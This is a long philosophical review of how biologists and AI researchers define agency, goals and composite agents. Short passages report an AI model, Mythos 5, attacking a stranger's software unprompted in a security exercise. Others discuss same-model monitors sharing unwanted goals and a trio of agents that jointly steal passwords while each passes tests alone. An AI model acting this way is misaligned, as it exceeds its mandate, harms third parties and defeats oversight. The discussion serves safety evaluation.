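Normativity is the hardest condition to define precisely. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) presents a formal model and argues that it meets all three conditions. The paper argues that the model meets the normativity condition because it can generate goals for feedback control, but concedes that it isn't fully clear how a system could determine "meaningful" goals internally. If feedback towards a target were enough for normativity, even a thermostat would meet the condition.

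In the theory of biological autonomy, which Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio set out in a 2015 book, an organism's standard of success comes from its need to maintain itself. Living things constantly wear out, so a cell has to keep replacing its parts, using energy and materials from outside. The parts also depend on one another. In a bacterium, the membrane holds the enzymes together, the enzymes build the membrane, the flagella move the cell to sugar, and the sugar supplies the energy to make more flagella. Moreno and Mossio call this mutual dependence closure of constraints. Reaching sugar counts as a success for the bacterium because it would cease to exist if it never reached any. A thermostat's existence, by contrast, doesn't depend on whether it keeps the room warm.

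This gives the theory a standard of error that doesn't depend on what the system usually does. A bacterium that swims towards a useless chemical is making a mistake, however reliably it does so. The free energy principle has no such standard, since it equates the states a system prefers with the states it is most often in.

But like Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure, the theory has trouble with goals that don't help an organism survive. A Pacific salmon swims hundreds of kilometres upriver, spawns and dies. Defenders of the theory can reply that the organisation being maintained extends across generations, but then it no longer belongs to the fish that is acting. They could also drop the requirement that every purpose serves survival, but then they would need another source for the standard.

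Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, look for purpose in the organisation of an animal's sensing and movement, which they think also maintains itself. They require a purposive action to start in relation to a goal, adjust when something gets in the way, and end appropriately, for example when the system registers success or gives up. It is doubtful that a bacterium swimming towards sugar meets this standard, because it goes on running and tumbling when it reaches the sugar. A language-model agent starts work when it receives a task, tries another command if one fails, and reports when it has finished. It seems to do better than the bacterium on all three requirements, but Barandiaran and Rama also require the goal to be part of a self-maintaining organisation, which the agent seems to lack.

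In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, the philosopher Fermín Fulda objects instead that closure of constraints explains how an agent is physically possible but not why it does one thing rather than another. A cheetah chasing a gazelle turns whichever way the gazelle jumps. An amoeba hunting a smaller cell shows a similar pattern, although it crawls and engulfs its prey. We can predict these turns from the goal and the circumstances, without knowing how either hunter replaces its proteins.

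Fulda proposes that biologists first identify agency by this flexible pattern of behaviour, then use closure of constraints to explain what produces it. A guided missile also shows the pattern. Fulda says missiles and thermostats are purposive but are not agents, because their goals come from a designer.

### Guidance from a larger field

In a third account, goal-directedness depends on how a system relates to something larger that surrounds it. Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, say that goal-directed things are persistent, meaning they return to their path after being knocked off it, and plastic, meaning they can find the path from many starting points.

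A dung beetle rolling its ball away from the pile, where other beetles might steal it, has both features. It climbs over stones, pushes through grass and crosses an experimenter's hand. It steers by the pattern of polarised light in the sky. When researchers fitted beetles with shields that blocked their view of the sky, the beetles could no longer find their way from the pile. Babcock and McShea argue that guidance almost has to come from outside. A beetle following a stored list of leg movements would be lost after the first bump, but a beetle steering by the light can still see it wherever the bump leaves it.

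Babcock and McShea call the larger surrounding structure a field. The bacterium's field is the sugar gradient. For a cell in an embryo, the field may be a chemical gradient that spans many cells and steers each towards its place. Gravity also counts as a field, so Babcock and McShea accept that a rock falling down a well is goal-directed to a minimal degree.

They distinguish agents from the rock by where the guiding field is. When a rip current carries a swimmer steadily away from the shore, the water directs her from outside. Another swimmer heads out to escape noisy children. Her wish for quiet, a large pattern of brain activity, directs a smaller centre that controls her muscles, and both are parts of her. The more layers of this kind a system contains, the more of an agent it is. The rock controls no part of itself, while the bacterium has a few layers and controls its own flagella.

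This account does not require a system to be alive. A torpedo that homes in on a ship's noise is persistent and plastic within a field of sound, and a machine with controllers nested inside other controllers could have some agency. The account is harder to apply to a language-model agent, because the prompt guides the agent but does not surround it in space.

More generally, the field doesn't determine what the goal is. Two beetles under the same sky can set off in opposite directions. The light helps each one keep a straight line, but something inside the beetle makes it leave the pile. Babcock and McShea accept that internal mechanisms are necessary, and say that their theory doesn't predict whether a given thing will behave in a goal-directed way when it enters a field. The theory therefore leaves out the prediction that alignment researchers most need.

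### The case against agency in biology

Some biologists think none of this theory is needed. In *Why agency and natural purpose should be kept out of evolutionary biology*, Svensson (2026) argues that what people perceive as agency is a historical product of natural selection. He allows that the concept can be useful as a metaphor and as a guide to research, but he thinks it adds little to our understanding of evolution and encourages people to treat evolution as if it were a person and to see adaptations everywhere. In a second essay, *Agency in evolutionary biology* (2026), he asks why past selection isn't enough to explain animals searching for food or regulating their temperature.

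James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne had made a similar case in *Biological agency*, which calls agency a concept without a research programme. They argue, among other things, that saying an organism has a goal explains nothing unless we can detect the goal independently of what the organism achieves. The philosopher Samir Okasha is also wary, saying in Philip Ball's essay *Is Life Just Different?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) that "agency" often seems to be only a fancy synonym for flexible behaviour, which biologists have always recognised.

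Ball replies in *A response to ‘Biological agency’* that natural selection produces goal-directedness but doesn't explain how it works. Similarly, an explanation of vision has to cover optics and nerves, not just the fact that vision evolved. We can predict from selection that foxes chase hares, but not which way a particular hare will turn, or whether a hungry fox will decide that the chase isn't worth the effort. Ball thinks a theory of agency should explain how animals weigh such things and choose between competing goals.

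Ball is right that the two explanations account for different things, but DiFrisco and Gawne's demand still has to be met. Using the word "agency" does not meet it, but experiments can. Selection presumably favoured the bacterium's receptors because they led it to food, so its goal could be described either as food or as whatever binds to those receptors. The two descriptions agree wherever the attractive chemicals are nutritious, but Adler's bacteria also swam towards useless chemicals that bound to their receptors, as only the second description predicts. The goal that best predicts a system's behaviour can therefore differ from the benefit that explains why the behaviour evolved, much as a trained AI system can pursue something other than what its developers rewarded it for.

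Svensson argues that agency adds nothing to the theory of how species evolve. Even if he is right, someone predicting what one organism or machine will do next may still need to know its goals.

### Whose purposes does an AI system have?

The philosopher Nicholas Shea agrees that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, have purposes. But in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* (2026), he argues that people impose those purposes from outside, whereas organisms have their own. He doesn't think that having your own purposes requires being made of living matter, so AI systems could come to have them too, and he already sees tiny hints of this. He suggests that developers can instead build increasingly powerful tools, leaving organisms as the only source of purposes.

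In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, the biologists Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) are more doubtful that machines could ever change in this way. They note that organisms descend from other organisms, make their own chemical components, and must constantly find food and avoid being eaten. They conclude that machines are unlikely to develop even minimal agency of their own, and that any agency a machine appears to have reflects that of its makers.

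Eric Xing and colleagues draw a different distinction in *Critique of Agent Model* (2026). They call a system "agentic" if its competence comes from workflows that engineers have built around it, and "agentive" if its capabilities arise within the system itself. They think a true agent's goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning should all be internal to it. This distinction concerns how a system works now, so it needn't match Shea's. A system could break down goals, plan and learn entirely by itself to serve a purpose that somebody else gave it. Xing and colleagues also propose a design for agentive systems, which they say would remain under human oversight.

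Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, assess organisms and machines by the same seven capacities, each of which comes in degrees. These include representing the environment, having goals, planning, learning and acting without outside control. A sponge larva can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner learns a map of the room and starts when there is enough dust. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent with modest abilities, and they contrast both with a grain of sand in a current. They accept that people currently set most of an AI system's goals, but deny that agency in general requires this.

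One objection to Shea's contrast is that the bacterium didn't choose its goals either, since natural selection shaped its receptors. One answer is that selection isn't a person and has no purposes to impose. The autonomy theory offers another answer, that the bacterium's existence depends on what it does. On this second answer, whether a machine has purposes of its own depends on circumstances that people could change. Suppose a language-model agent had to earn money to rent the computer it runs on, and would stop for good if the money ran out. Its existence would depend on its actions, although people would still make and repair the hardware. Soto and Sonnenschein could exclude it because it doesn't produce its own components. Someone who thinks that purposes come from having to act in order to continue existing would find it harder to exclude.

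### Where a goal came from and how dangerous it is

Shea's contrast may matter for deciding whether an AI system can have interests that people ought to respect, but it gives little reason to think AI systems are safe. Shea says that current systems lack purposes of their own even when they start to pursue goals that nobody intended. Such systems can still be dangerous, just as a missile is dangerous even though its goals are entirely derivative.

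Much of the risk comes from how a system pursues its goal. Chai and Railton point out that the passenger in a driverless taxi names a destination without specifying every turn, and that a system is useful as an agent because it works out the steps itself. This freedom also reduces people's control over what it does. Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project during its security exercise although nobody had asked it to, and it didn't need a purpose of its own to do so.

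The origin of a goal can still affect how a system behaves and how easily people can change the goal. If a system's goals arose from its need to maintain itself, it might value survival for its own sake and not merely as a means to finishing a task. Its goals might also be harder to change. An administrator can give a language-model agent a new task by editing the prompt, but no one can remove a bacterium's need for energy. Yet a goal that developers instilled by accident during training may also be hard to remove, even though it came from outside. Knowing whether people can find and change a goal is therefore more useful for safety than knowing whether the goal is the system's own.

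### What stands in the way of a common theory

*Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025) describes how the long debate about purpose in living things has centred on comparing them with artefacts, whose purposes come from outside. Such a difference would not mean that organisms and artefacts need separate theories. An experimenter can move a food source or change the effects of an action whether the system evolved or was manufactured, and the theorems about world models don't depend on what an agent is made of or who gave it its goal. Agents can be sorted by material and origin within a single theory, just as one theory of magnetism covers both natural and manufactured magnets.

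Living things maintain themselves and machines generally don't, an important difference because it affects which goals a system is likely to have. But a theory can treat staying alive as one possible goal among many, which is also the best way to explain why Pacific salmon spawn even though they die afterward.

The standard of success is a greater obstacle. A bacterium that swims to a useless chemical has failed according to the autonomy theory, but it has reached its goal according to a theory that infers goals from behaviour. The two verdicts answer different questions, so neither is wrong, but a single definition of "goal" can't produce both. A common theory would need one term for the outcome that a system's behaviour tracks and another for the standard for judging that outcome. That standard might be survival or reproduction for an organism, and the developers' intentions for an AI system.

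A living cell also doesn't fit the usual mathematics. A Markov decision process has a fixed list of states and actions, and the agent choosing among them normally lasts for the whole task. When *E. coli* runs out of glucose in water that contains lactose, it makes new proteins to take in and digest the lactose, which changes the actions available to it. In good conditions it divides about every twenty minutes, and the mathematics has no rule for deciding which of the two new cells is the original agent. Existing formal theories can describe a cell swimming up a gradient, but they have no general way to describe an agent that rebuilds and copies itself. Software raises the same problem, since a language-model agent with enough access to a server could install new tools, edit its own instructions or start a second copy of itself.

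## Agents made of smaller agents

The two cells from a dividing bacterium usually separate, but the cells from a fertilised egg stay together and build an animal, which finds food for all of them. People also form firms, and developers run teams of AI agents that divide up a task. A general theory would have to explain when such parts form a larger agent, and how the larger agent's goals relate to those of its parts.

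### Goals larger than a cell

The cells of an embryo can make up for large disturbances. When experimenters put a tadpole's developing eyes and jaws in the wrong places, the organs move along unusual routes and stop once they form a roughly normal frog face. A kidney tubule normally has about ten cells around its circumference. If experimenters make the cells much larger, a single cell bends around itself to form a tubule of the same width.

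The biologist Michael Levin (2019), in *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, concludes from such cases that a group of cells can pursue goals that don't exist for any one of them, such as the shape of a face. He uses "goal" as cyberneticists do, for a target that a system moves towards using feedback. In his account, a self is any set of parts that work together towards such a target. He defines its scale by its "cognitive light cone", the range in space and time of the events it can measure and try to affect. A tick's cone covers little more than its immediate surroundings. A dog's is larger but doesn't reach the next town or the next month, while a person may work for something decades away.

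In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), he adds that every known mind consists of parts, and that the whole has memories and goals that no part has alone. *Collective intelligence* (2024) suggests how a body can direct its cells without controlling each step. The body changes the conditions its cells respond to, and the cells work out the steps themselves, much as a firm gets work done by paying people to do it.

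Levin applies the idea to cancer. When a cell loses electrical contact with its neighbours, it stops helping to maintain an organ and works only for its own growth. In his view the cell's self has shrunk from the organ to the single cell, without the cell becoming any more selfish. Experimenters have made pigment cells in genetically normal tadpoles behave like a spreading cancer just by changing the voltage of certain other cells. They have also used the opposite change to stop human cancer genes from causing tumours.

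### Two-headed flatworms

Levin's group used planarians, flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a fragment, to study where a body's target might be stored. In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients* (2017), Durant, Morokuma and colleagues cut the heads and tails off genetically identical worms. They kept the trunks for three days in octanol, which blocks the channels through which neighbouring cells exchange electrical signals, then moved them to plain water. After three weeks, 25% of the trunks had grown a head at each end, 72% looked normal, and the rest had no eyes and no clear front or back.

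Octanol washes out of the worms within a day, but its effect lasted. When the researchers cut both heads off 100 of the two-headed worms in plain water, all 100 grew two heads again. They also cut 155 of the treated worms that looked normal, some of them eight weeks after the first operation, and 23% grew two heads. The researchers had assumed that the treatment hadn't worked on these worms.

The normal-looking worms had the usual distribution of stem cells, and the head and tail genes the researchers checked were active in the usual places. But the voltage across cell membranes, which normally differs between a worm's head and its tail, was unusual. In the worms that went on to grow two heads, the tail had a voltage like a head's. The researchers then cut 102 two-headed worms and gave them a drug that shifts the voltage the other way. Of these, 34% grew back with one head and continued to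 do so through at least four rounds of cutting. All 102 worms in the comparison group stayed two-headed.

The drug result matters most because it indicates that the voltage helps cause the outcome and isn't just a sign of it. However, the dye showed voltages only in the outermost layers of cells, and genes that nobody checked may also play a part. Still, the researchers permanently changed the number of heads, a property of the whole worm, without altering any DNA.

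This may not amount to a goal. Durant and colleagues also describe the voltage pattern as a switch, and a light switch stays where someone leaves it without pursuing anything. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne reject the idea that organisms have a kind of agency that physiology can't explain. The flatworm result doesn't support that idea, because voltage is part of physiology. If the body plan is a goal, the cells should reach it by a different route when something blocks the usual one. The tadpoles' faces support this prediction, but the flatworm experiment changed the target and didn't test for other routes.

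Levin accepts that the light cone also needs work before anyone can measure it. It describes how far a system's goals reach, not how well the system pursues them. A worldwide network of thermostats that all followed one fixed rule would have a larger cone than a dog.

### Problems that only the whole can solve

In *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, Watson (2023) looks at a system's ability instead of its reach, asking how well it resolves the conflicts, or frustrations, between its parts.

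Suppose two couples live in different towns. Each couple gets 3 points for living together, and two friendships between the couples are each worth 1 point if the friends live in the same town. The total is 6. If one person moves to the other town, the total falls to 4, because the move splits a couple and reunites only one pair of friends. If that person's partner follows, it rises to 8. But no one will move first if they each consider only the immediate result of their own move.

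To get from 6 to 8 one move at a time, the group has to drop to 4 on the way. Watson calls this delayed gratification and treats it as goal-directed behaviour. But random shaking can have the same effect. When a piece of metal is heated and cooled slowly, its atoms jolt out of poor arrangements and settle into better ones, yet few people would call the metal an agent. Watson suggests that the ability belongs to the whole if the whole acquired it through experience that changed the relationships between its parts. For example, partners who had learned to move together would take the group straight from 6 to 8, even if nobody had ever rewarded the group as a whole.

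This is a promising way to show that a whole can do more than its parts, but it doesn't show that the whole has a consistent goal, which is harder to guarantee than it seems.

### Consistent members, inconsistent group

Suppose the three directors of a firm have to decide what to build, and rank the options like this:

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Laboratory | Factory | Shop |
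| Ben | Factory | Shop | Laboratory |
| Cara | Shop | Laboratory | Factory |

A board of three directors, Ann, Ben and Cara, chooses by majority between plans for a laboratory, a factory and a shop. Ann and Cara prefer the laboratory to the factory, Ann and Ben prefer the factory to the shop, and Ben and Cara prefer the shop to the laboratory. Each director has a consistent ranking, but the board's preferences go in a circle, so no utility function fits them. If the board paid an architect for each change of plan, three votes could bring it back to its first plan with less money, which all three directors would regret. Whoever sets the order of the votes can also choose the winner. For example, someone who wants the laboratory can hold the first vote between the factory and the shop, which the factory wins, and the second between the factory and the laboratory, which the laboratory wins.

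The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century, and in 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that changing the voting rule doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose a rule turns every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. If it also respects unanimous preferences, and its ranking of any two options depends only on how the members rank those two, then it always follows the strict preferences of one particular member. A team of three AI agents could therefore fail a consistency test that each agent passes individually.

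Giving every member a veto prevents cycles. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) considers a committee that makes a change only if it leaves no member worse off by that member's own standards. Each accepted change benefits someone and harms no one, so the committee can never return to where it started, and no trader can exploit it. But its preferences are incomplete. When its members disagree about two options, it keeps the one it has. Ann, Ben and Cara disagree about every pair of options, so with vetoes they would never change their first plan.

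Wentworth also shows that, conversely, any preferences without cycles over a finite list of options match those of some veto committee. A market is one example, since its traders exchange goods only when nobody loses by it. What the market ends up holding depends on which traders got rich along the way, so a single utility function can't describe it. He suspects that the human mind is also closer to a set of negotiating parts than to a single maximiser. But the theorem is about behaviour, and a system that chooses like a committee needn't have anything like members inside it.

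He has since changed his mind about how stable such committees are. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and Lorell argue that the members can gain by signing contracts that fill the gaps in their joint preferences, as John and David did with their pizzas. That argument requires at least one pair of options that all the members rank the same way. The three directors have no such pair, so the argument doesn't show that they would gain by signing a contract.

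### One theory for every scale

A few researchers want a scale-free theory, which would describe cells, people and firms in the same terms. *Aligning what?*, an entry in Shallow Review's survey of AI safety research, lists Richard Ngo and Jan Kulveit among those working in this area, and estimates that the area has the equivalent of five to ten people working full-time.

Ngo, who left OpenAI to do independent research, set out his proposal in 2025. He begins with a problem in combining several expected-utility maximisers into one. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that, under fairly mild assumptions, the combined utility function must be a weighted average of the members' own. Suppose Alice and Bob each get 1 unit of utility per cake, and there are ten cakes. With weights of 0.51 for Alice and 0.49 for Bob, the combined utility is 5.1 if Alice gets all the cakes and 5.0 if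 they share equally, so Bob gets nothing. With equal weights, every division gives a combined utility of 5, so the combined agent is indifferent between them.

This example depends on each cake being worth as much as the last. If utility were the square root of the number of cakes, equal weights would favour five each. Ngo's point about honesty is stronger. Bob can gain by exaggerating how much he likes cake, so the members need a procedure that each of them does best by following, such as letting one person cut the cake and the other choose.

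Ngo also starts from the opposite end, with a single agent as described by active inference, a theory closely related to the free energy principle. In this theory, a goal is a belief so firm that the agent acts to make it true. Ngo would divide the agent into subagents that bet on predictions in a market, bid for the right to carry out their plans, and vote on values. One voting rule he considers is to follow a ballot drawn at random, which would give each of the three directors' plans a one-in-three chance, with no cycle. He calls the whole arrangement coalitional agency, and conjectures that utility maximisers that bargained well would often arrive at something similar. The market's prices would be the whole agent's beliefs, and the results of the subagents' votes would be its goals.

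The mathematics of auctions, voting rules and Harsanyi's theorem is well developed, but the conjecture that connects them has no comparable mathematics, and Ngo presents it as a rough sketch.

In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), Kulveit describes what a theory would have to do but doesn't claim to have one. It should represent the whole and its parts as the same kind of mathematical object, so a theory in which agents vote and produce a contract doesn't qualify. The objects must have something like beliefs and goals. The theory must also describe conflict between levels, for example when a firm becomes more of an agent by leaving its employees less freedom. Kulveit hopes for a breakthrough like game theory, which gave soldiers, gamblers and economists a common mathematics of conflict.

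One reader responded with a small formal model, in which a choice counts as intentional if some combination of beliefs and goals would make it the only best choice. Suppose two players each choose heads, tails or a coin toss, and both choose the toss. Each player's choice can be intentional, because a toss is the best move for someone who wants to match an opponent who can foresee and counter any definite choice. But the pair's joint choice can't be intentional, because two tosses give an average over four definite outcomes, and an average can't be better than the best of them. The players therefore count as two agents but not as one. If both had chosen heads, the pair would have counted as an agent too. The reader calls the model extremely simplistic, but it provides a definite test for when smaller agents form a single agent, which the larger proposals can't yet provide.

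### What counts as one AI system?

Pando, an aspen grove in Utah, has some 47,000 trunks growing from one root system, so it could be counted as one tree or many. In 2025, Kulveit compared language models to Pando because it is also unclear what counts as one individual in their case. There are at least four candidates for the individual, and each calls for different safety measures.

| Unit | What it consists of | What safety tests have to cover | How to stop it |
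|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers set by training, which can run many conversations at once | All the behaviour that different prompts can bring out | Withdraw or retrain the model |
| Character | A stable way of behaving, such as that of a helpful assistant | Whether prompts or long tasks can displace it | Change the training or the prompt |
| Conversation | One run, with its own instructions and history | How behaviour changes as the history grows | End the run |
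| Team | Several runs, perhaps of different models, with shared tools and files | The members working together | Stop every member and anything that could restart them |

Mythos 5's behaviour in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise provides evidence for two of these. The results can be described as many agents, one per conversation, most of which behaved well, or as a single agent, the weights, that misbehaved some of the time. Adding an instruction not to attack prevented the attack in most replays of the worst run. The weights hadn't changed, so what the model pursued depended partly on the conversation. But different models attacked at very different rates in the same simulated exercises, so the tendency also depends on the weights. Ending a conversation in which the model is attacking stops that attack but doesn't make the model any less likely to start another.

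Tests of a model's preferences pool answers from many conversations, so how to interpret them also depends on the choice of unit. If a third of a model's conversations ranked the options as Ann does, a third as Ben does and a third as Cara does, the pooled answers would form a cycle even though each conversation was consistent. An evaluator might wrongly conclude that the model had no stable goals to worry about.

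Where a model's goals come from matters most for monitoring, such as when a developer has one copy of a model check another copy's work. If goals come mainly from each conversation's instructions, the checker is a separate agent with a different job. If they come from the weights or the character, both copies may share the same unwanted goal, and the checker may let a harmful action through. Until it's known which is true of a given model, it's safer to use a different model as the checker.

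*A Phylogeny of Agents*, by the research group Equilibria, considers a firm run entirely by AI systems. One can describe the firm as a market, as a system that predicts its inputs or as a single utility maximiser, and it may seem aligned under one description and misaligned under another. The harm it does is the same under all of them, so a safety evaluator doesn't have to choose one. But the evaluator can't approve the firm by approving each of its members separately. One agent might compile a list of a company's staff, a second might write a polite message asking people to confirm their passwords, and a third might send out whatever it receives. Each could pass a test on its own, so the evaluator would have to test all three together to discover that they steal passwords.

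## Whether agency depends on the observer's choices

An evaluator who tests three AI agents together has chosen to treat them as one system. Abel and colleagues argue that every judgement about agency depends on choices like this. They divide the 2009 account by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde into four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to reach that goal. Before checking each condition, an observer has to decide what would count as meeting it, and in their view the system itself doesn't determine that decision. They call the four decisions together a reference frame, and expect judgements about agency to depend on one however agency is defined.

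### Four choices about a thermostat

The observer first has to decide what the system is. The thermostat might be the box on the wall, or the box together with the heater. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or as a separate object depending on how they are using it. Similarly, if a program chooses its actions with a neural network, the observer can draw the boundary around the whole network or only its last few layers. In 2019 Nan Jiang showed that moving the boundary can change important properties, such as which policy is optimal. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that each agent has its own division between itself and its environment, which includes all the other agents, along with wind and gravity.

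The observer must also identify the source of the action. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, most people trace the event to the ball and its operator, not to the wall. Kenton's causal test makes such judgements precise, but its result depends on which variables are in the diagram. If a thermostat's diagram contains only the dial setting, the temperature and the heater, the heating seems to start with the thermostat, but adding the person who turned the dial makes it seem to start with that person.

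The observer also needs a rule for which goals count, because every behaviour fits some goal. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* counts "human well-being" as a goal but not "pick actions that start with the letter A", and says there is no known theoretical way to draw the line. For the thermostat, most people would accept "keep the room near 20°" and reject "convince everyone that it is a thermostat". Abel and colleagues point out that any such rule, such as a preference for simple goals, comes from outside the system.

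Finally, the observer has to decide what counts as adapting. A thermostat changes its output when the temperature changes, so it adapts if any response to input counts, but not if its rule has to change. A thermostat that learns when people are at home seems to pass the stricter test, but an observer can also describe its learning as one fixed rule that takes the whole history as input.

These arguments show that observers have choices, but not that every judgement about agency depends on those choices. Abel and colleagues claim only that, in some cases, two plausible sets of variables give different answers about whether a system is the source of its actions. A healthy adult might still count as an agent under every plausible frame. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical, and leave an exact definition of a frame and a formal proof to later work. No such proof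 seems to have appeared.

### Goals and mistakes

The claim about goals has the most mathematical support, which comes from inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of rewards from behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits anything a system does. That explanation is easy to dismiss when a mouse finds the cheese in one maze after another, because a mouse that cared about nothing would do so only by luck. Inferring the reward is much harder if the system may make mistakes.

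Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function, which specifies what the person wants, and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases and errors. The observer knows the policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner, but for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. For example, someone who burns the dinner may be a poor cook who wanted a good meal or a skilled cook who wanted to burn it.

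Suppose a mouse always makes the best move for reaching the cheese. At least four descriptions fit:

| What the mouse wants | How it plans | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese, worth 1 | Picks the move with the highest expected reward | Goes to the cheese |
| To avoid cheese, which is worth −1 | Picks the move with the lowest expected reward | Goes to the cheese |
| Nothing; every outcome is worth 0 | Follows a fixed rule that ignores rewards | Goes to the cheese |
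| To make exactly the moves it makes | Picks the move with the highest immediate reward | Goes to the cheese |

The mouse in the second row is perfectly anti-rational. Suppose moving right gives a 70% chance of cheese and moving left gives 30%. The rational cheese-lover compares 0.7 with 0.3, picks the higher number and goes right. The anti-rational cheese-hater compares −0.7 with −0.3, picks the lower number and also goes right. If someone moves the cheese, both mice change direction. They act identically in every situation, so you can't tell them apart by experimenting on their surroundings.

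Armstrong and Mindermann show that the sensible description need not be the simplest. Turning the first row into the second takes only two minus signs, which add very little to the length of a program. The last two rows need little more than a copy of the policy. Any complete description must contain enough information to produce the policy, so none can be much shorter than these. A preference for simplicity therefore gives the observer little reason to choose the first row. Counting computing time as well as length doesn't solve the problem.

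For people, the sensible description may even be the longest of the four. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible description would have to specify how much of each price was bias and how much was preference. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of their argument as an informal conjecture. Their formal results also assume a reasonable programming language, because the length of a description depends on the language.

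All four descriptions predict the same behaviour, so any of them works for predicting what the mouse will do. The choice matters when trying to help the mouse, because a robot that accepted the second row would take the cheese away. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, and that behaviour alone can't supply them. They think people can usually agree about each other's preferences because they already share such assumptions.

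### Predicting behaviour in new settings

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows what the system would do in every situation, but a real observer has seen it act in only some. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how well such an observer can predict the system's behaviour in a changed environment. They assume that the system maximises a known measure of success and has learned the true effects of its actions in its original environment.

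Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. In the original environment, 40% of patients have blood pressure in a certain range. In this group, B cures everyone and A cures half. The AI then has to treat patients who also take another drug, which puts everyone's blood pressure in that range. The original data don't show how the other 60% would respond to either treatment with their blood pressure in that range, so B might cure anywhere from 40% to 100% of all patients, and A from 20% to 80%.

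Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that fit the original data equally well. In one, B would cure 80% of the new patients and A 20%. In the other, B would cure 40% and A 80%. An AI that had learned the first model would choose B, while one that had learned the second would choose A. The observer can't predict the AI's choice because they don't know which model it has learned.

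The observer can rule out A if B's worst case is better than A's best case. Suppose 90% of the original patients had been in the range, with the same cure rates. B would then cure at least 90% of the new patients and A at most 55%, so the AI would choose B. Past behaviour is therefore a better guide when the new conditions were already common. Bellot and colleagues give the exact condition for ruling out an action when the change fixes a variable at a known value. Observing the AI in more environments can narrow the possibilities. But an observer who knows only that something will change, not how, can't rule out any action.

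These results assume that the observer knows the AI's goal, which is often uncertain. Suppose the AI has its own notion of health, which agrees with the official measure in at least 90% of the cases that are healthy by that measure. With the original figures, this raises the most that the AI could rate B below A from 40 percentage points to 64. If the observer knows nothing about how the two notions are related, they can't rule out anything from the AI's behaviour.

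This uncertainty is different from frame-dependence. In the medical example, the observer has already chosen a boundary and a set of variables, and there is a fact about which model the AI has learned, which more evidence might reveal. Whether the heater is part of a thermostat depends on where the observer draws the boundary, so more evidence can't settle it.

### Relative quantities can obey laws

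Velocity also depends on the observer's frame of reference, yet physics has exact laws about it. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre a second on a train moving at 30 metres a second, someone seated on the train will measure the passenger's speed as 1 metre a second, and someone beside the track will measure 31. The two observers can convert one speed into the other, and they agree about whether the passenger reaches the next carriage. A theory of agency could work similarly if it had rules for converting between frames.

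One such rule exists for the simple choice of which signals to call actions and which to call observations. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent relative to an interface, which is a set of possible actions and a set of possible observations. Anything that produces actions in response to the history is an agent, and anything that produces observations is an environment. If an observer swaps the two sets, the thermostat becomes the environment and the room becomes the agent.

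They then measure influence in each direction. An agent's plasticity is how much its observations influence its actions, and its empowerment is how much its actions influence its later observations. They prove that the thermostat's plasticity equals the room's empowerment, and that its empowerment equals the room's plasticity, so observers who disagree about which is the agent can still agree on the numbers. They also suggest that a system is an agent if and only if it has some of both. A broken thermostat that sends the same signal whatever the temperature has no plasticity, so it isn't an agent. A working thermostat is an agent by this definition, but so is the room, so the definition may be too broad.

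Velocity depends on the observer's frame of reference, but physics has rules for converting it between frames, so dependence on the observer's choices doesn't rule out a theory of agency. Such a theory still has to be found, because nobody has comparable rules for changing the list of variables or the standard for meaningful goals.

### Choosing between frames

A particular question gives someone a reason to choose one frame over another, so Abel and colleagues go too far in calling the choice arbitrary. A homeowner predicting what will happen when a window opens should consider the thermostat, the heater and the room together. With that frame, the homeowner can correctly predict that the heater will come on and the room will return to 20°. Someone who wants to know whether next year's model will cope with a new kind of heater should include the manufacturer. The two frames lead to different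 conclusions about whether the system adapts, but each is the right one for its question. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest choosing between frames by their predictive or explanatory power.

The same test applies to the ant colony in *A Phylogeny of Agents*. An economist might call the colony a market, and other specialists might describe it differently. Anyone can block one of the ants' paths or move their food, and a description that predicts the wrong response is less useful for prediction.

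Evidence about how a system works can sometimes distinguish the cheese-lover from the anti-rational cheese-hater, even though prediction can't. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice holds a very strong hand that loses only if Bob has both of the remaining tens, and she calls rather than folds. Her call makes sense if she wants money and goes by the odds, since Bob is unlikely to hold both tens. It also makes sense if she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and goes by his confident manner, which suggests that he does hold them.

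If Alice were a computer program, an observer could settle the matter by reading her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below half. But the observer would still have to establish that a variable labelled as her chance of winning represents that. The variables in a neural network don't have labels, so researchers have to work out what each part represents.

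For some machines, the difference between the two mice may be only notational. Many programs minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward, and engineers regard these as two ways of writing the same thing. A description of a person can be wrong in more ways, because people have feelings and considered views about what they want.

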